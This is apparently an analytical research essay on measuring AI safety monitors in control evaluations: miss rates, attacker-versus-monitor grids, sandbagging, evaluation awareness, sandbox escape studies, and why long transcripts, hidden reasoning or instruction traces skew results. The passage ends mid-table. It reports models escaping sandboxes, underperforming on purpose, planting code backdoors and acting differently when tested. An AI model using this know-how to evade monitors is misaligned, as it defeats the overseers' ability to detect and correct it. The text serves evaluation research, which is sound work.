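Evaluators can avoid this judgment by counting only runs in which the side task succeeded and reporting what fraction of those the monitor missed. SHADE-Arena's ROC curves use only such runs, because Anthropic wanted to leave out attempts too weak for a monitor to be expected to notice. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) also gives miss rates for successful attacks. This method excludes refusals automatically, so a model that refuses nine times in ten can have the same miss rate as one that never refuses.

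The miss rate over successful attacks also excludes failed attacks, which creates a bad incentive. Evaluators often have a red team, a group that produces attacks to expose a monitor's weaknesses. If they judge the red team by this miss rate, the team can improve its result by making the attacker fail whenever the monitor would have caught it. In the invented example below, the monitor would catch 80 of 100 attacks, and the attacker deliberately abandons 60 of those 80.

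| | Attacker completes every attack | Attacker abandons 60 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 100 |
| Side task succeeds | 100 | 40 |
| Successful and flagged | 80 | 20 |
| Successful and not flagged | 20 | 20 |
| Miss rate over successful attacks | 20% | 50% |
| Uncaught rate | 20% | 20% |

The miss rate rises from 20% to 50%, although the monitor is the same and no additional attacks get past it. This can happen without cheating if a red team tries many sets of instructions and keeps whichever gives the highest miss rate, since it may end up with instructions that make the attacker give up easily.

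The uncaught rate doesn't reward this, because an abandoned attack still counts as a run. But it falls whenever the model refuses, so a red team would have to spend its effort on persuading the model to cooperate. Counting over attempts sits between the two, and is only as good as the evaluator's rule for telling a refusal from a failure. I would put the most trust in results that give the raw counts at every stage: runs, attempts, successes and unflagged successes. A reader can then calculate all three rates. (A real attacker might also hold back when it expects to be caught, but that choice needs a score of its own.)

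### Why a score may understate ability

Developers use low attacker scores as evidence that a model is safe. The first claim in the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The company also lists as a limitation that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes. A model can score below its real ability because it refuses the task, recognizes the test, or underperforms on purpose, or because the evaluators failed to elicit that ability.

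Refusals are the easiest of these to see. Mythos 5.2 refused in nearly two thirds of its sandbox runs even with its safeguards off. But a model that had come up with the harmful goal itself would have no instruction to refuse, so those runs are best treated as missing data about its ability. Evaluators can also try to prevent refusals, as Anthropic did in SHADE-Arena by telling the attackers, but not the monitor, that the environment was a mock.

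How often a model attempts something depends heavily on how the situation arises. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, where something outside the sandbox would help them finish. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Simple measures at deployment cut this rate by up to 96%.

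Siren and AISI's test measured different kinds of attempt, so a success rate from one may not hold for the other. The models in Siren were taking a shortcut in their assigned work, while Mythos 5.2 was following an instruction to escape, and the two tests used different sandboxes. Multiplying that fifth to a third by the 45% from AISI's test, which gives about 9% to 15%, is therefore not a valid way to estimate the chance of an unnoticed escape.

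Weak elicitation is harder to detect, because an attacker that lacked time or tools produces the same low score as one that lacked ability. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in AISI's hacking tests, the model's performance rose with the amount of computing it could use during the task. It was still rising at the largest budget, 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). These were not control evaluations, but performance on a long side task could easily depend on the budget in the same way, and a score from a small budget would then be too low.

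An attacker's score also depends on the setup. SHADE-Arena normally gave attackers a scratchpad where they could reason unseen by the monitor. Without it, side task success and evasion both fell for the three best attackers. Some of the loss in side task success came from simple execution errors, such as copying a key incorrectly. But more help does not always improve elicitation, as the hints showed. An evaluator has to try several setups and use the one that works best for each model, which takes time and money. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of development and soaring computing costs are putting pressure on evaluators as capabilities become harder to measure.

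A model that deliberately underperforms could mislead even a well-funded evaluator. *CTRL-ALT-DECEIT Sabotage Evaluations for Automated AI R&D* tested deliberate underperformance on MLE-Bench, a benchmark of realistic machine learning tasks. Agents asked to do worse on these tasks managed to hit specified performance levels below their real ability. The paper also added side tasks that involved sabotaging code, such as planting a backdoor in a model. Monitors were good at detecting the code sabotage, but the results suggest underperformance is harder to detect.

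Sabotage is easier for a monitor to catch than deliberate underperformance, probably because sabotage puts something into the code that the monitor can find, whereas an underperforming agent may only leave out a good idea or stop too early. Honest agents often do both. A monitor is therefore a poor way to check whether an attacker being scored was really trying. Combining the judgments of several monitors worked well in the study, but the study still concluded that monitoring might not be reliable enough where the stakes are high.

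These agents underperformed because the researchers told them to. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, made the same distinction in January. It reported that models could sometimes underperform strategically when prompted, but that there was not yet evidence of them trying to do so spontaneously. This is some reassurance about the models of the time, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds because monitors have trouble finding spontaneous underperformance.

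Models now very often recognize that they are being tested. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told that a monitor was watching.

A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to measure how often models do act on it. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal state went through transcripts of behavioral audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in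 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction.

Suspecting a test could raise or lower an attacker's score. The model might hide its ability, which would lower the score. It might also cooperate more readily because it believes that no one can get hurt, which is why Anthropic told the SHADE-Arena attackers that their environment was not real. Comparing runs with and without signs of suspicion would help, but when a model considers the possibility of a test in 96% of runs, only 4% are left for comparison. Those runs may also be unusual in other ways, such as having shorter tasks or giving the model less reason for suspicion.

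## Separating the attacker's skill from the monitor's

If a monitor misses 20% of an attacker's successful attacks, the attacker and monitor could both be strong or both be weak. More runs with the same pair would make the 20% estimate more precise, but they wouldn't show which is true.

Changing one model at a time helps separate the attacker's skill from the monitor's. Anthropic's 2024 test used the same attacker against two code reviewers, so the difference in the attacker's success rate came from the reviewers. But an evaluator can't tell from two results whether the better reviewer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would have the same advantage against a different attacker. To find out, an evaluator has to test every attacker against every monitor, which statisticians call a crossed design. The results form a grid with one row for each attacker and one column for each monitor.

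A full grid of attackers and monitors needs fewer runs if the monitors read transcripts after the work is over. The evaluator can then run each attacker once and give the same transcripts to all the monitors, so ten attackers and ten monitors need ten sets of runs instead of a hundred. The monitors also face identical attacks, so none gets an easier batch by luck.

### A model with two skills

The simplest way to analyze the grid is to give each attacker one skill and each monitor another:

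log-odds of going unflagged = attacker's skill − monitor's skill

The odds are the chance that an attack goes unflagged divided by the chance that the monitor flags it, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A miss rate of 50% gives odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, while a miss rate of 20% gives odds of 1/4 and log-odds of about −1.39. Psychologists use the same equation, known as the Rasch model, to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of exam questions.

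Suppose an evaluator has three of the four miss rates for two attackers and two monitors:

| | Monitor P | Monitor Q |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker X | 50% | 20% |
| Attacker Y | 20% | ? |

Replacing monitor P with Q divides X's odds by four, from 1 to 1/4. Replacing attacker X with Y also divides the odds by four. If the two effects are independent, making both changes divides the odds by 16. Odds of 1/16 correspond to a probability of 1/17, so the model predicts a miss rate of 5.9% for Y against Q. Subtracting percentages instead would give 50 − 30 − 30, or −10%, which is impossible.

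To turn this into skills, the evaluator has to choose a reference model and assign it a skill. If P's skill is set to 0, then X's is 0, Q's is 1.39 and Y's is −1.39. If P's skill is set to 5 instead, the others all rise by 5 and the predictions stay the same. The data determine only the differences between skills, so a reader needs to know the reference model and its assigned skill to interpret a skill of 1.39.

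Separating the two skills matters when evaluators compare results over time. Suppose the typical miss rate is 20% in two consecutive years' grids, and all the models in the second grid are new. Attackers and monitors may both have improved a lot, or neither may have improved. Keeping one old monitor in the new grid solves the problem, because its skill hasn't changed. The same problem can occur within a single grid. If two companies each test their attackers only against their own monitors, the two sets of results have no attacker or monitor in common, so nobody can tell which company has the better monitors.

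A monitor that catches every attack is also a problem, because an observed miss rate of zero has no finite log-odds. If a monitor catches 100 out of 100 attacks, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its true miss rate is below about 3%, but not how far below.

### When the fourth result doesn't fit

Suppose the evaluator then tests Y against Q and finds a miss rate of 25% instead of the predicted 5.9%. The odds of a miss are 1/3, more than five times the predicted 1/16. Q is better than P at catching X's attacks but worse at catching Y's, so a single skill value for each monitor can't describe the results. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the result depends on the particular pair of attacker and monitor.

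*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, gives an example of how a monitor's performance can depend on the agent it is paired with. If an agent's record is accurate but in French, a monitor that doesn't understand French can't use it. That monitor might be excellent with every other agent. In the invented grid, Y and Q might be related models that overlook the same things.

The evaluator should check that the gap isn't noise before trying to explain it. With 100 successful attacks for each pair, the difference between 25% and 5.9% is about 3.6 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. With 20, it is only about 1.6 standard errors. This calculation ignores uncertainty in the thresholds, which further weakens the evidence.

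A larger grid gives more chances to check the model. Two attackers and two monitors produce four results, and the model has three numbers to fit, which leaves one check. Ten of each produce 100 results, with 19 numbers to fit, which leaves 81 checks. An evaluator can then see whether the bad predictions are scattered at random or concentrated among AI models from the same developer.

Failed attacks can produce a spurious interaction. Suppose two attackers are equally hard to spot, but one always completes the side task and the other completes it half the time. A weak monitor misses 80% of successful attacks and a strong one misses 20%. The uncaught rates, which count all runs, are 80% (weak monitor) and 20% (strong monitor) for the reliable attacker, and 40% and 10% for the other. From the first three rates, the model would predict 4% for the last, not 10%. The miss rate over successful attacks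 avoids this problem, so it is the better figure for the grid.

### Related models

There is good evidence that language models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. It finds more agreement between models that share a developer or a base architecture, and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone, and also finds that errors become more similar as models become more capable.

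Choosing a monitor from another developer may help less than one would hope. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), two models judged the same fixed claims. Using models from different families made their errors less correlated but did not remove their shared blind spot.

These studies are better evidence about pairs of monitors than about an attacker paired with a monitor. They suggest that a second monitor will miss many of the attacks the first one missed. A crossed grid can directly test the separate question of whether a monitor is also worse at catching attacks by a related model.

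*Control OSWorld* reports part of such a grid. The table gives catch rates at a 3% false alarm rate for monitors that saw only the attacker's actions and screenshots.

| Attacker | Claude Haiku 4.5 as monitor | GPT-5.0-mini as monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85% | not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 78% |

Here the monitor from the attacker's own family did far better, whereas a shared blind spot would have made it do worse. Haiku did worse because it gave GPT-5.2's harmless runs an average suspicion score of 21, compared with 9 for Sonnet's and 8 for Opus's, and so needed a much higher threshold to keep false alarms down. *Control OSWorld* does not establish whether Haiku is a weaker monitor in general or is just poorly calibrated to GPT-5.2.

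The missing results would help to settle this. If GPT-5.0-mini is simply the better monitor, by the same margin everywhere, the two-skill model predicts that it would miss only about 3% of Sonnet's attacks. A miss rate of 30% would suggest instead that each monitor does best with its own family. (The Claude attackers and GPT-5.2 had different attack instructions, so each row describes a model together with its instructions.)

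An attacker and monitor are most closely related when a model monitors itself. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write code and then rate whether it was correct. When the code appeared in a new conversation as user input, the ratings separated working from broken code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC was 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the code in the same response. The bias was much weaker or absent when the model rated work by other models or by people.

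A grid could easily miss this effect. The effect depended on where the code appeared in the conversation, and telling a model that it wrote the code made little difference by itself. A control evaluation normally gives the monitor a finished transcript in a fresh conversation, so a model might score well on its own transcripts in the grid and do worse in a product where it reviews its work as it goes. Khullar and colleagues warn that developers who test monitors on fixed examples could overestimate them for this reason.

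### Elo ratings

Elo ratings, used in chess, are the two-skill model on a different scale. A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. In the invented grid, dividing the odds by four corresponds to 241 points, so Q's rating is 241 points above P's and Y's is 241 points below X's. Under the model, Y is 482 points below Q, which gives the same 5.9% as before.

In a control evaluation, the attacker and the monitor have different jobs, and a model can be good at one and bad at the other. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) therefore gives each model two ratings, one as an attacker and one as a monitor. Chess players need only one because both sides play the same game. The paper tests every attacker against every monitor, then chooses the ratings that best match all the win rates at once. This makes more sense than updating ratings after each game, as chess does, because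 a fixed model doesn't improve or decline the way a player does.

The researchers used four games. The first was the party game Mafia, in which villagers try to identify a secret killer. In the second, debaters argued opposite sides of a question before a judge. In the third, which was closest to a control evaluation, the attacker added a hidden fault to a program and the monitor inspected the code. The fourth was a simulated story in which an AI tried to escape from the company that built it.

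Engels and colleagues then compared each rating with the model's general ability, measured by its Elo score on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. In Mafia, the monitor's rating rose faster with general ability than the attacker's did. In the debates and the escape story, the monitor's rating rose while the attacker's hardly changed. In the code game, the attacker's rating rose faster. So in these games, with the models of early 2025, greater general ability did not consistently favor either the attacker or the monitor.

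In the code game, an attacker's rating measured programming ability more than stealth. An attacker lost whenever its hidden fault didn't work, even if the monitor didn't catch it. More capable attackers won more often because more of their faults worked, but their working faults were no more likely to get past the monitor.

The formula also fits some games better than others. It assumes that a weak enough player will lose almost every time, but a debate judge who guesses between two sides is right half the time. And because ratings reduce each model to one number per role, they can't show an interaction between particular models. Checking for one requires the full grid of results, which Engels and colleagues print.

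### METR's study of attackers and monitors

METR published a grid in January 2026 with older and newer models as both attackers and monitors. METR calls the evaluation SHUSHCAST and describes the work as early. The evaluation combines 6 main tasks with 9 side tasks. The main tasks come from HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks. They range from looking up a vote count on Wikipedia, which takes a person about two minutes, to a machine learning exercise that takes several hours.

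The side tasks take a person between about 10 seconds and 2 hours. Some are harmless in themselves, such as counting the odd numbers in a list, and others are not, such as installing a software package with a known severe vulnerability. METR told the monitors to look for an agent pursuing any task other than the assigned one.

Each monitor gave each transcript a probability, and METR set a separate threshold for every pair of attacker and monitor so that the monitor flagged 5% of that attacker's harmless runs. This gives all pairs the same false alarm rate, even when the monitor treats an attacker's normal work as unusual, as Haiku seemed to with GPT-5.2. But each pair's threshold is noisy, which made some confidence intervals about 50 percentage points wide.

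The main result is the uncaught rate for each pair of attacker and monitor. METR also reports this rate for only the runs in which the side task succeeded. The second rate is useful because the attackers differed in how often they refused or failed. GPT-5 failed the side task in 9% of its runs, and o3-pro almost always refused some of the side tasks.

METR used time horizons to compare models of different strength. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a large set. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon is expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert an hour.

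Monitors with longer time horizons caught more attacks, while attackers with longer horizons went uncaught more often. When the monitors couldn't see the attackers' reasoning, the uncaught rate rose with the ratio of the attacker's horizon to the monitor's. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) suggests that such evidence could show which safeguards are necessary and how cheaply developers can provide them. For example, a developer might look for the weakest monitor that is good enough for a given agent.

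The ratio of the two horizons fits the two-skill model because the logarithm of a ratio is a difference between two logarithms. If both skills rise by the same amount each time a model's horizon doubles, the miss rate depends only on this ratio. A 10-minute attacker against a 5-minute monitor would then give the same miss rate as a 10-hour attacker against a 5-hour monitor.

But the two skills may rise at different rates, as they did in the games of Engels and colleagues. Suppose each doubling of the horizon adds 1 to a model's skill as an attacker but only 0.7 to its skill as a monitor. If an attacker and a monitor start with equal horizons and a miss rate of 20%, then after both horizons double five times, the ratio of their horizons is still 1 but the miss rate is about 53%. METR's trend is therefore a reasonable guide for models like those in the study but a risky one for models with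 much longer horizons.

The horizons are also estimates, and METR marks some in the study as less certain. They depend on the tasks used to calculate them, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and revised many of the existing ones. METR has also warned that its task suite gives unreliable measurements above 16 hours, which makes it hard to place the strongest models on the trend.

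METR lists the lack of elicitation and the small set of tasks as the two main limitations. It did not optimize the attackers for doing two tasks at once or prompt them to conceal their reasoning. Few runs involved an interesting strategy, and METR thinks attackers could do substantially better. The monitors could also have had better instructions.

The effect of elicitation on the trend depends on which models it would help. If it raised every attacker's skill by the same amount, all the miss rates would rise but the ranking of attackers would stay the same. If it helped the most capable attackers more, which seems likely since they can carry out more complicated plans, the trend would be steeper than METR found. Better instructions for the monitors could have the opposite effect. The study only measures how these models behave with simple instructions, which isn't enough for a developer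 worried about a determined attacker.

### What the monitor is allowed to read

A monitor's skill depends on what it can read, so a full grid needs a third factor besides the attacker and the monitor. METR tested this by showing monitors some transcripts with the attacker's reasoning and some without it. These are the average catch rates across monitors:

| Attacker | Reasoning hidden | Reasoning visible |
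|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 78% |

These figures come from METR's correction of July 23, 2026. The post first gave 39% and 92% for GPT-5, and a correction in January changed them to 30% and 88%. The opening summary still reports that access to reasoning raised the catch rate against GPT-5 by more than 50 percentage points, but the corrected difference is 28 points, little more than half that.

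Access to the agent's reasoning still made much less difference for monitors watching Sonnet 4.5. METR offers two possible reasons. Monitors already caught Sonnet very often without its reasoning, which left less room for improvement. METR also had only summaries of Sonnet's reasoning, but GPT-5's in full.

Log-odds give a rough way to check the first of these. When the monitor could see GPT-5's reasoning, the model's odds of going unflagged fell by a factor of about 3.7. The same factor would have reduced Sonnet's miss rate from 28% to about 10%, but the rate fell only to 22%. Lack of room for improvement doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. The summaries may well explain the rest, but the data can't prove it because the two comparisons used different runs. At OpenAI's request, METR used only OpenAI monitors on GPT-5's transcripts with visible reasoning. It also left out the main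 tasks that weren't already public, because it could not get visible reasoning without letting the provider retain the data.

Guan and colleagues also found that a monitor's performance depended on the attacker. For most models, a monitor that read only the reasoning did much better than one that read only the actions and final answers, and a monitor that read everything generally did best. The exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was the hardest of the tested models to monitor from its reasoning but relatively easy to monitor from its actions. A ranking of models by how easy they are to monitor can therefore depend on what the monitor sees.

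All the monitors in that comparison came from OpenAI, and OpenAI's models tended to score best on monitorability from reasoning. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that these scores may be inflated because the agent and the monitor use language in similar ways. A second column in the grid, with a monitor from another company, would have tested this.

*Control OSWorld* varied both what the monitor could read and when it had to decide. In one version, the monitor, Haiku 4.5, gave a score after reading the whole transcript. In the other, it scored each step before the attacker carried it out, and a flag counted only if it came in time to stop the side task. The table gives the catch rates against Sonnet 4.6 at a 1% false alarm rate. "Visible text" means what the agent writes to explain its actions, not its private reasoning.

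| | With visible text | Without visible text |
|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript | 85% | 64% |
| Step by step | 49% | 8% |

Given the other three results, the simple model applied to these two factors predicts a catch rate of about 23% for the last one. The actual rate was 8%, so losing the text and having to decide early lowered the catch rate more together than their separate effects would suggest. *Control OSWorld* traces this to the first steps of a run. With little context and no explanation, the monitor often gave harmless steps high scores, which forced the threshold up.

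A result for "Haiku against Sonnet" could therefore be anything from 8% to 85%, depending on the setup. The benefit of giving a monitor more computing power to think also depends on what it can see. Guan and colleagues found that this extra computing power improved a weak monitor's results against a strong agent, and improved them faster when the monitor could read the agent's reasoning.

### Transcripts the monitor can't read

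Giving a monitor more to read can also backfire. Every language model has a context length, the most text it can take in at once, and older models tend to have shorter ones. When a transcript was too long for a monitor, METR recorded a suspicion score of 0, as if the monitor had read it and found nothing suspicious. This happened in 23% of runs for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.7% for DeepSeek R1, and under 4% for every other monitor.

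A monitor that can't read 23% of the attacks can't catch more than 77% of them. If it catches 60% of the attacks it does read, its measured catch rate is only 46%. Harmless transcripts it can't read also get a score of 0, so the evaluator can lower the threshold a little and still have 5% false alarms overall. This usually recovers only a little of the loss.

Most of the unread transcripts came from attackers with visible reasoning, because the reasoning made the transcripts longer. The grid can therefore make GPT-3.5 Turbo look especially bad at monitoring those attackers, when in many cases it never read the transcript. Readers could mistake this for an interaction between the attacker and monitor models, or even for evidence that seeing the reasoning makes monitoring worse. METR says that fixing the problem might significantly change the trend with time horizons for these attackers.

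METR also shows the results for only the runs that every monitor could read. In those runs, visible reasoning made the attackers easier for every monitor to catch. But this leaves out the longest transcripts, and METR suspects that the remaining ones are easier to monitor. A developer that would leave long transcripts unread in practice should count them as misses, but someone comparing the judgment of two monitors should leave them out or split them into pieces that both can read. METR was working on splitting transcripts this way.

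Splitting a transcript may help even when it fits in the monitor's context window. *Classifier Context Rot* tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 on transcripts containing dangerous actions, with and without 800,000 tokens of harmless activity added. The monitors missed the actions 2 to 30 times more often in the longer versions. The researchers adjusted each monitor's instructions to keep false alarms below 2%, but did not measure the rate precisely. Comparing the same monitor on short and long transcripts is therefore more reliable than ranking the three monitors.

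An attacker that produces long transcripts can therefore get a higher skill rating without being better at hiding what it does. Evaluators can check for this by reporting transcript length for each row of the grid and comparing attackers on transcripts of similar length.

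## Which test attacks the evaluator uses

Before release, a model has usually made few or no real attacks, so evaluators have to test the monitor on substitutes. Researchers call the procedure that produces these substitutes an attack policy, and the measured miss rate is the rate for the attacks that policy produces. Developers want to know a different quantity, which *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026) defines as the probability that, once the agent is in use, the monitor fails to flag the transcript containing the agent's first dangerous action.

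Ordinary misbehavior is easier to forecast because the model produces examples of it. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with older OpenAI models and had a newer model write the next reply. They counted how often the reply was bad in any of 20 ways, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. Over three releases, the predicted rates correlated at 0.91 with the rates in actual use, on a logarithmic scale. But this method only finds what a model does in ordinary conversations, so it can't supply transcripts of an attack that the model has never made.

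### How much the choice matters

Griffin and colleagues, most of them at AISI, tested a monitor built on GPT-5.4 that OpenAI formerly used in production. In the main tasks, an agent managed an organization's cloud infrastructure. With the monitor and the 30 tasks held fixed, the measured miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23% depending on how the researchers prepared the test attacks.

The 95% confidence interval for the lowest figure was 0% to 1.2%. It accounts only for chance variation in the tasks, the transcripts and the monitor's answers, so it doesn't show that the monitor would miss at most about one attack in 80 if the attacks were different. More runs of the same kind would have narrowed the interval around 0.2% without moving the estimate closer to 23%.

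The way of counting doesn't explain the range of miss rates either. These rates cover only successful attacks, but when Griffin and colleagues used a stricter measure that also counts flagged failures against the attacker, one of the high rates fell from 20.8% to 17.5%.

The exact percentages may not carry over to other systems, because the agent in the study, Qwen 3.8 27B, is less capable than the monitor, while developers mostly deploy agents at least as capable as their monitors. The size of the range is more important, because a low miss rate in a system card might have been high with other test attacks.

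In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue that a test score supports a conclusion about new cases if the test cases are independent of the model, are drawn at random from the same population as the new cases, and are numerous enough. They also argue that any broader conclusion requires stating extra assumptions and supporting them with evidence.

Extra runs in a control evaluation help only by adding cases. The test attacks are a sample from one procedure, so the rate at which the monitor misses them is a good estimate for further attacks from that procedure. To apply this rate to deployment, an evaluator needs what Griffin and colleagues call a legitimacy argument, an explicit reason to think that results on the test attacks are informative about real attacks. They say evaluators rarely spell one out.

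### Three mismatches between test and use

The substitutes differ from real attacks partly because they come from an altered agent. To get an attack at all, the evaluator changes the agent's instructions or uses a different model. Even if the evaluator runs the same model that the developer will deploy, instructions that the model won't have in deployment may lead it to produce attacks that it would almost never produce otherwise.

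Models that rate their own work do better on substitutes than on that work. Khullar and colleagues point out that a developer who uses substitutes to set such a monitor's threshold might therefore get a lower catch rate than intended, or a larger share of false flags.

The environments are artificial too, because evaluators don't want to run attacks on a live system. In *Simulated Control Evaluations*, Olmo, Zhang and Tracy (2026) measured how much this can distort a result. They used LinuxArena, a group of software environments in which attacks can safely run, as a stand-in for the deployment. They then tried to predict the results there from 1,000 attacks in a separate test setting, BashArena, with the same attacker setup and five monitors.

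The result they predicted was a safety score:

safety = P(flagged) / [P(flagged) + P(not flagged and side task succeeds)]

With thresholds set for a 5% false alarm rate, the predictions from BashArena had a typical error (root mean square) of 10.1 percentage points, so a monitor with a predicted safety of 90% could easily have had an actual safety of 80%.

Olmo and colleagues then had a language model simulate LinuxArena. For each command from the attacker, the simulator made up a response based on the environment's code and a record of an honest agent doing the same main task. The attacker's commands never ran, so a second model had to judge whether the side task would have succeeded. The typical error still fell to 3.6 points, which was lower than with real responses from a different environment.

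The simulation was less reliable for individual side tasks. Five of the 92 accounted for about half of the squared error in the predicted success rates. One change made simulated transcripts harder to tell from real ones but also made the predictions worse. The attacker had the same instructions in the simulated and real runs, so the 3.6 points don't include any error from altering the agent. Olmo and colleagues also had to use one test setting as a stand-in for deployment, so the error for a real company's systems could be larger.

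Williams and colleagues had similar trouble with ordinary misbehavior. Their worst prediction for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking," a form of reward hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2 in production, about 21 times as many. Most of this error came from differences between the test and production environments. They calculate that the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the two environments had matched.

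The evaluator also decides what counts as harm. AISI's side tasks included weakening an organization's security controls, but a dangerous agent might do something that nobody wrote a side task for. It might also act in an unexpected way. For example, in a real incident, a monitor missed nearly all of Claude Mythos 5's actions, and the transcripts had a feature that, as far as Griffin and colleagues know, no published test attack had reproduced.

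Getting the unaltered agent to attack would remove only the mismatch in instructions. The environment would still be artificial, and the harm would still be one the evaluator had thought of.

### Traces of the test instructions

Evaluators delete the side-task instruction before the monitor reads the transcript, but they normally leave in what the attacker wrote while following it. An attacker told about a "main task" and a "side task" is more likely to use those words in its reasoning. The words can also appear in its code, as comments or variable names, so a monitor that reads only actions may see them too.

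An attacker may repeat the phrase "side task" from its instructions, and the transcript then seems to show the monitor an agent working on something nobody requested. Griffin and colleagues found that monitors often quote the phrase when they explain a flag. Words that describe the harm cause the same problem, since an attacker whose instructions use the word "exfiltrate" is more likely to write it. A model with a harmful goal of its own would have no such instructions to repeat, so the evaluation gives the monitor credit for detecting the evaluator's wording.

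Suppose 60% of the test attacks contain a trace of this sort, and the monitor catches 98% of those but only 70% of the others. Its measured catch rate is about 87%. If real attacks contain no traces and are otherwise like the test attacks, the monitor will miss 30% of them, more than twice the 13% or so that it missed in the evaluation.

Traces can also make a monitor look worse than it is. Sometimes wording left over from the test instructions suggests an innocent explanation for the harmful work, and the monitor accepts it. This is a real weakness only if a deployed agent might write something similar without those instructions.

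Evaluators can avoid particular phrases in the attacker's instructions, but they can't avoid every word for the task they are giving it. They could compare catch rates for transcripts with and without obvious traces of the instructions, although an attacker that echoes its instructions may be careless in other ways too. The examples from Griffin and colleagues don't show whether these traces raised or lowered the miss rates in their study overall, or by how much.

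### The argument from conservativeness

Many evaluators would say that test attacks don't have to resemble real ones as long as they are harder to catch. On this view, a monitor that catches exaggerated attacks will also catch real ones, and the added difficulty leaves a margin that covers any other flaws in the test.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) applies this argument to a related problem, novices who try to get dangerous help from an AI assistant. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.) The developer in the example hires testers who are more competent than the novices on average, gives them at least as many resources and as much information, and pays them large sums for getting past the safeguards. If these testers seldom succeed, novices should succeed even less often.

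The argument is fairly convincing there because both groups are people, and we know roughly what makes people better at such things. It is less convincing for an AI attacker whose real attacks nobody has seen. Suppose a monitor would miss 30% of a model's real attacks. In the test, the evaluator gives the attacker extra help, which by itself would raise the miss rate to 60%. But traces of the instructions give away so many attacks that the miss rate falls to 20%. The test is then milder than reality, even though every choice the evaluator made deliberately made it more severe.

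Griffin and colleagues describe a dilemma in choosing how severe a test should be. If a monitor does badly on a very severe test, its defenders can dismiss the test as unrealistic. But good performance on a milder test is only weak evidence that the monitor works, because real attacks may be harder to catch.

Their results fit both points. The 0.2% miss rate on the milder attacks would have been falsely reassuring if they had stopped there, as the 23% on the stronger attacks shows. The 23% isn't an estimate for deployment either, but discounting it requires arguing that the milder attacks are more like real ones, and there are no real attacks by this agent to compare them to.

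OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra contains a mild form of this discounting. OpenAI says it takes Astra's ability to evade monitors seriously, but adds that the findings are "largely based on adversarial evaluations" and points to Astra's better behavior in its alignment tests. This better behavior is a good reason to expect fewer attacks, but not to expect the monitor to catch more of them.

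Evaluators could make a bad result harder to dismiss by deciding in advance what miss rate would lead them to delay a release or replace the monitor. Similarly, Williams and colleagues fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the rates in use against which the predictions would be scored. They then reported no support for one of their preregistered hypotheses, that their method would beat assuming no change from the previous model.

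Such a commitment doesn't help with the other half of the dilemma, because an evaluator can't include a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. A monitor that passes a severe test has done better than one that passes a mild test. But according to Griffin and colleagues, surviving even their strongest attacks would not by itself establish that a monitor is reliable in deployment.

### Ranking monitors with severe tests

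A severe test may still be useful to someone who gives up on estimating the miss rate in deployment, because it can expose weak monitors and show which of two monitors is better.

Such a test gives stronger evidence when it exposes weaknesses. If a monitor misses a third of the attacks in a test, and traces of the instructions don't explain the misses, there are attacks it can't catch, whether or not they are typical. The developer can study them and try to improve the monitor. Olmo and colleagues found that descriptions of simulated attacks helped a monitor catch attacks it had not seen before. Its partial AUROC for false alarm rates up to 20% was 0.84 with these descriptions and 0.77 with descriptions of attacks from BashArena.

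Ranking monitors is harder. Griffin and colleagues gave the same monitoring instructions to GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.8 27B, and tested both models on the cloud tasks and on software tasks from LinuxArena. The table gives miss rates for three of their methods for preparing attacks, labeled A, B and C.

| Attacks | GPT-5.4, cloud | Qwen, cloud | GPT-5.4, software | Qwen, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
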